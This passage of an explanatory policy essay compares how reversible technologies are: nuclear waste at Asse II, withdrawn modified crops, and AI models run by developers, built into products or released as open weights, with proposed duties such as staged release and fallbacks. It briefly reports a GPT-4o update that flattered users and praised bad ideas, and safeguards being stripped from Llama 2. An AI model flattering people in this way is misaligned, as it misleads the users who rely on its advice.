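Between 1967 and 1978, West Germany put about 126,000 drums of radioactive waste into an old salt mine called Asse II, with no plan to take them out. Salt water has been entering the mine since 1988, according to BGE (2025), the federal company that now runs it. German law requires BGE to retrieve the waste before closing the mine.

In 2020 BGE planned to start retrieving the drums in 2033. Its *Construction of Asse 5 shaft pushes back retrieval* (2026) explains that BGE has since abandoned that date because it must first build a new shaft through difficult ground. The shaft's hoist may be ready in 2039, 61 years after the last drums went underground, but BGE cannot yet say when retrieval will begin.

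BGE spent €739 million on the mine from 2022 to 2025, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Fortgang, Kostenentwicklung und Verwaltungssteuerung bei der Rückholung der radioaktiven Abfälle* (2026). That is about €5,900 per drum, and BGE has not yet retrieved any. The government says it cannot estimate the total cost until the plans are more detailed. Not all of the money is for retrieval, because some goes on keeping the mine stable and collecting the water. But accessible storage would almost certainly have been cheaper if the government had chosen it in the 1960s.

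### Genes that outlasted their approval

The EU can end its approval of a genetically modified crop, but the plants may not disappear. In 2007 it withdrew approval for three types of modified oilseed rape after their owner, Bayer, decided not to seek renewal. Officials expected stocks to be gone by 18 April that year, according to one of the original decisions on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. For five years they allowed food and animal feed to contain accidental traces of the modified rape, up to 0.9%.

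Traces kept turning up, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2022/736* (2022) suggests that seeds had lain dormant in the soil or spilled during harvesting in Canada, the only country that had grown the plants commercially. The Commission lowered the limit to 0.1% but extended the tolerance period four times, to the end of 2025. In November 2025 it extended the period again, to the end of 2028, according to the grain trade association Gafta (2025). The amounts have been shrinking, and the withdrawal did not follow any finding of harm. Still, the EU expected the product to leave the market within months, and clearing it will have taken at least 21 years.

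A grass that the company Scotts had genetically modified to resist weedkiller escaped from its test fields and spread in Oregon. The US Department of Agriculture later agreed to stop regulating it. Carol Mallory-Smith, a weed scientist quoted in Newsweek's *USDA Agrees to Not Regulate Genetically Modified Grass On the Loose*, objected that growers who had gained nothing from the grass were now expected to control it.

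### Three tests of reversibility

The measures of reversibility introduced earlier (time, cost and what remains) apply to any technology. The modified oilseed rape did well on time but badly on what remains, while Asse has done badly on all three. Who pays also matters, as the growers in Oregon found.

For AI, the results depend on who holds the model:

| Form of deployment | Time to stop | Cost of stopping | What remains |
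|---|---|---|---|
| Model run by its developer | Hours | Users lose the newest model but can usually switch to an older one | Advice people have followed, code they have installed and habits they have formed |
| Model built into other firms' products | Hours to cut off, but perhaps months to replace safely | Outages, retesting and new contracts | The same, plus reorganised work and staff who never learned the old method |
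| Open-weight model | Nobody can stop every copy | Authorities would have to find each user | The same, plus the model itself and every modified version |

Being able to stop a model quickly helps much less if people notice the harm late. Suppose a model does $1 million of damage a day. If people notice after three days, being able to stop it in one day instead of 30 reduces the total damage from $33 million to $4 million. If they take five years to notice, the same improvement reduces the total by less than 2%, from $1,855 million to $1,826 million.

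### Switching off a model that its developer runs

OpenAI has withdrawn versions of its model GPT-4o several times. In April 2025 an update made the model so flattering that it praised plainly bad ideas, and the company began restoring the previous version three days later. OpenAI's tests before release had not specifically measured flattery. Restoring the old version ended the problem, but it could not undo any decisions people had made on the model's advice.

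That August, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on the same day. Many users protested, some because their work depended on the old model and others because they had become attached to its manner. Within a day OpenAI promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026 after two weeks' notice. By then only 0.1% of users were choosing it each day, though that could still have been hundreds of thousands of people.

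OpenAI was able to withdraw GPT-4o immediately, but restored it when users complained. The second withdrawal, six months later, caused less disruption, probably because most users had moved to newer models by then. A company that withdrew a popular model because of a suspected slow harm would face the same pressure to restore it, with less to show users to justify the decision.

The US government forced a more abrupt withdrawal in June 2026. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an order, received on 12 June, that barred foreign nationals from using the company's two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic believed the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, but thought the weaknesses found with this method were minor. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company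 had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

Access returned on 1 July. *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (McCann, 2026) puts the length of the suspension at 19 days. Fable came back with extra safeguards that redirected some cybersecurity questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

The evidence on how users managed in the meantime is anecdotal. A developer's post, *Claude Fable 5 Went Offline in 72 Hours*, complained that customers had received no grace period in which to migrate. *Anthropic Pulled Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes moving automated work to Opus 4.8 so that no projects stalled. That post claims six days of use before the shutdown, although the models had been public for only three, so its details are unreliable. The switch to Opus 4.8 is still believable because Anthropic's other models kept running.

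This was an easy test of reversibility. Anthropic had released the models on 9 June, according to the timeline in Willison (2026), so hardly anyone could have come to depend on them. An order that covered all of a developer's models, or arrived two years after release, would have been much more disruptive.

Better evidence comes from Italy, where the data protection authority's action led OpenAI to block ChatGPT for about four weeks in 2023. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. But the use of tools to get around the block also rose, so part of the recovery may have come from people who were still using ChatGPT.

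### Models built into other products

A developer can cut off a business customer as fast as any other user, but the customer then has to replace the model. A different model may respond differently to the same instructions, so a hospital or bank would have to test its whole system again. Recovering from a faulty product can take much longer than withdrawing it, as a security update from CrowdStrike showed in July 2024. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but it had already crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Technicians had to repair many of them by hand, and flight cancellations continued for days.

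Companies can make an AI model easier to replace by keeping it separate from the rest of the system. Tewari calls this modularity and measures it by the share of later improvements in AI that an installed system can use without a costly rebuild. Suppose a system costs 180 to install and earns 100 this year. Next year's AI is equally likely to be no better or three times as valuable, and next year's money counts for nine-tenths as much. Waiting a year and installing only if the AI has improved is worth 54. Installing now is worth 10 plus 90 times the share of improvements that the system can use, so it is better only if that share is above 49%.

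Some firms will pay for reversibility out of self-interest, because the design that lets them upgrade a model also lets them leave its supplier. They have less reason to pay for the parts of reversibility that protect other people. A bank, for example, gains from being able to change suppliers cheaply, but it gains little from helping former customers correct the old model's wrong decisions.

A new model also cannot restore how people worked before. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of chatbots in secondary schools, which may be impossible to remove even after it becomes clear that they harm learning. A school could block the software quickly, but its teachers may have redesigned their courses around it, and students who never learned to write an essay alone cannot repeat those years.

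### Weights that anyone can copy

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download and run. In April 2024, researchers at Microsoft published an open-weight model called WizardLM-2 and took it down within about a day because they had forgotten to test it for toxic output. By then, people had copied it and posted it elsewhere. As with the oilseed rape, the owner could stop supplying the product but not remove it from circulation.

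Users can also remove a model's safeguards. In 2023 Pranav Gade and colleagues stripped them from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model may be safer. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues (2025) filtered material related to biological weapons out of the training data, and the resulting models resisted extensive retraining on such material. But the models could still use such information if someone supplied it in a question. Filtering also works only for dangers the developer has foreseen.

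In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees warned that American companies were coming to depend on Chinese open-weight models, which are cheap, capable and easy to customise. According to The Record, they named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, and said removing the models later would take years. They recommended keeping the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models.

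"Years" is plausible for a company that has retrained a model on its own data and built several products around it, but less so for one that already uses many models. Airbnb's chief executive said in 2025 that its customer service system ran on 13 models, so replacing one should be manageable. The Chinese developer also cannot switch off a copy that an American company has already downloaded, or raise its price, which makes this an unusual kind of lock-in.

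That independence is a large part of the case for openness. A company running its own copy of a model would have been unaffected on 12 June 2026. Hospitals can use an open model without sending patients' data to anyone, and researchers can study it without asking permission. Open models also give customers an alternative to a few large suppliers. Nobody else can force a company that uses an open-weight model to change, which makes the model more reversible than a closed one for the company but less reversible for society.

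In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights. It recommended that the government watch for dangers and prepare to act if they appeared. This was reasonable for the models of the time, which seemed to add little to what people could already do. But watching for dangers gives less protection with open models than with models that their developers run, because a government that found a serious danger in an open model could stop only the next one. The case for caution before release is strongest when a model is clearly more capable than every open model already available.

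### Who can order a recall in Europe?

The EU's AI Act distinguishes between withdrawing an AI system, which stops further supply, and recalling it, which means getting it back from the organisations using it or disabling it. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and to fine developers that refuse. It may first negotiate with the developer and accept binding promises instead. Developers have until August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply with the act.

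National authorities deal with finished products that contain AI. If they find that a product breaks the rules and endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, they can order its withdrawal or recall, usually within 15 working days.

No recall of a general-purpose model under the act had become public by early December 2026. The power was then only four months old, so this is weak evidence about whether the Commission would use it. Regulators also have other tools, as the Italian case shows. The American order relied on export controls, a clumsy way to deal with a suspected safety problem because they targeted users' nationality, which does not determine how dangerous a request is.

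A recall order would work well against a model on the developer's servers. With an open-weight model, the Commission could make the developer take down its own download page, but the developer cannot disable copies on other people's computers. The power to recall a model also does not make it less disruptive to stop using one. If hospitals had no other way to read scans, the Commission might hesitate to recall a model even with good evidence against it, much as governments hesitated to withdraw fuels and drugs that people relied on.

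### Five duties that would make stopping easier

Governments could reduce that cost by imposing duties before dependence develops. A general duty to keep AI "reversible" would have the weakness that the submission from the Université de Pau et des Pays de l'Adour found in the French law, so each duty needs something that an inspector can measure:

| Duty | Main cost | How an inspector could check | Harm it cannot undo |
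|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Most users wait for the new model | Compare user numbers with the approved limits | Damage that appears after the last stage |
| Holding period before publishing weights | Researchers and small firms wait | Compare the dates of first service and publication | Anything discovered after publication |
| Tested fallback | Slower or less accurate work during drills | Choose the day of the drill and measure the results | Mistakes made before the switch |
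| Exit plans for critical services | A second supplier and repeated testing | Watch the service change suppliers | Faults that all suppliers share |
| Preserved skills | Time spent working or training without AI | Test a sample of staff without AI | Harm to people the AI has already failed |

**Staged release** lets a developer serve a model to a small group first and expand in steps. If a fault visibly harms one user in 10,000 within a week, a first stage with 10,000 users has a 63% chance of revealing at least one case, and a stage with 50,000 users has over a 99% chance. If the new model is worth $10 million a day more to its users than the old one, making 90% of them wait 30 days costs about $270 million. That may be worthwhile to catch a serious fault that shows quickly, but the delay provides almost no information about a harm that takes ten years to appear.

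**A holding period** would require a developer to run a new model on its own servers for, say, six months before publishing the weights, so it could still switch the model off if something went wrong. OpenAI tried a version of this in 2019, when it published GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months. Two recent graduates released their own copy of the largest version in August, more than two months before OpenAI did. A delay therefore protects people only while nobody else can publish something similar.

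Model weights can also leak. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model only to approved researchers, but the weights appeared on a public forum within about a week. A holding period would therefore need good security as well as an end date.

An American holding period would not bind Chinese developers. If it delayed ordinary American models, more companies might build on Chinese ones, increasing the dependence that the House chairs want to reduce. The holding period should therefore apply only to a model clearly more capable than any open model already available. Regulators could assess other models without a delay, using the safety record of similar models already in circulation.

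**A tested fallback** is another way of doing the work, with people, older software or a different model. In June 2026 Opus 4.8 was the fallback for some Anthropic customers, but only because the government's order did not cover it. A fallback from the same developer may also share the new model's faults. Developers would have to keep older models available and secure, much as the French operator has to maintain an unsealed store.

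Regular drills would show whether the fallback works. If AI makes a department 20% more productive, working without it for one day every quarter would reduce the department's yearly output by about 0.3%. The drills would have to start with work where mistakes are easy to correct, because a failed drill in a hospital emergency department could harm patients.

Since January 2025, EU law has required banks and insurers to have tested **exit plans** for any supplier of digital services that support their critical functions. Another EU law gives cloud customers the right to switch providers with no more than two months' notice, and providers normally have 30 days to complete the move. Governments could also require tested exit plans from hospitals, electricity grid operators and benefit offices that rely on frontier AI.

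The supervisor should require a real change of supplier from time to time, since a written plan can leave out the old system's undocumented quirks. A small clinic can't afford two AI suppliers, so regulators could limit the duty to large organisations or let small ones share a backup. If every model had the same fault, changing suppliers would not help, and the organisation would need people who could do the work themselves.

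**Preserving skills** can mean giving some patients worse care. In the colonoscopy trials described earlier, AI raised detection by an average of 8.1 percentage points. If doctors did a fifth of their examinations without AI to stay in practice, they would miss growths in about 16 more patients per 1,000 overall. Some of those growths would never become dangerous, but the policy would still be hard to justify to a patient whose doctor missed a cancer.

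For work such as reading scans, doctors can avoid this drawback by recording their own opinion before they see the AI's. This takes more time, but every patient still gets the AI's help. The recorded opinions would also show each year whether the doctors' unaided performance was declining, which would give a regulator early evidence of a slow harm.

Not everyone has to keep the skill. The US Naval Academy stopped requiring its students to learn navigation by the stars in the late 1990s, when satellite navigation seemed to have made it unnecessary. It brought the subject back in 2015 because of fears that an enemy could disable the satellites. The US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching it and helped the Navy rebuild its course. Similarly, governments could pay a few hospitals and training programmes to keep teaching medicine without AI. That would cost much less than making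 every doctor practise without it, though retraining a whole profession from such a small base would take years.
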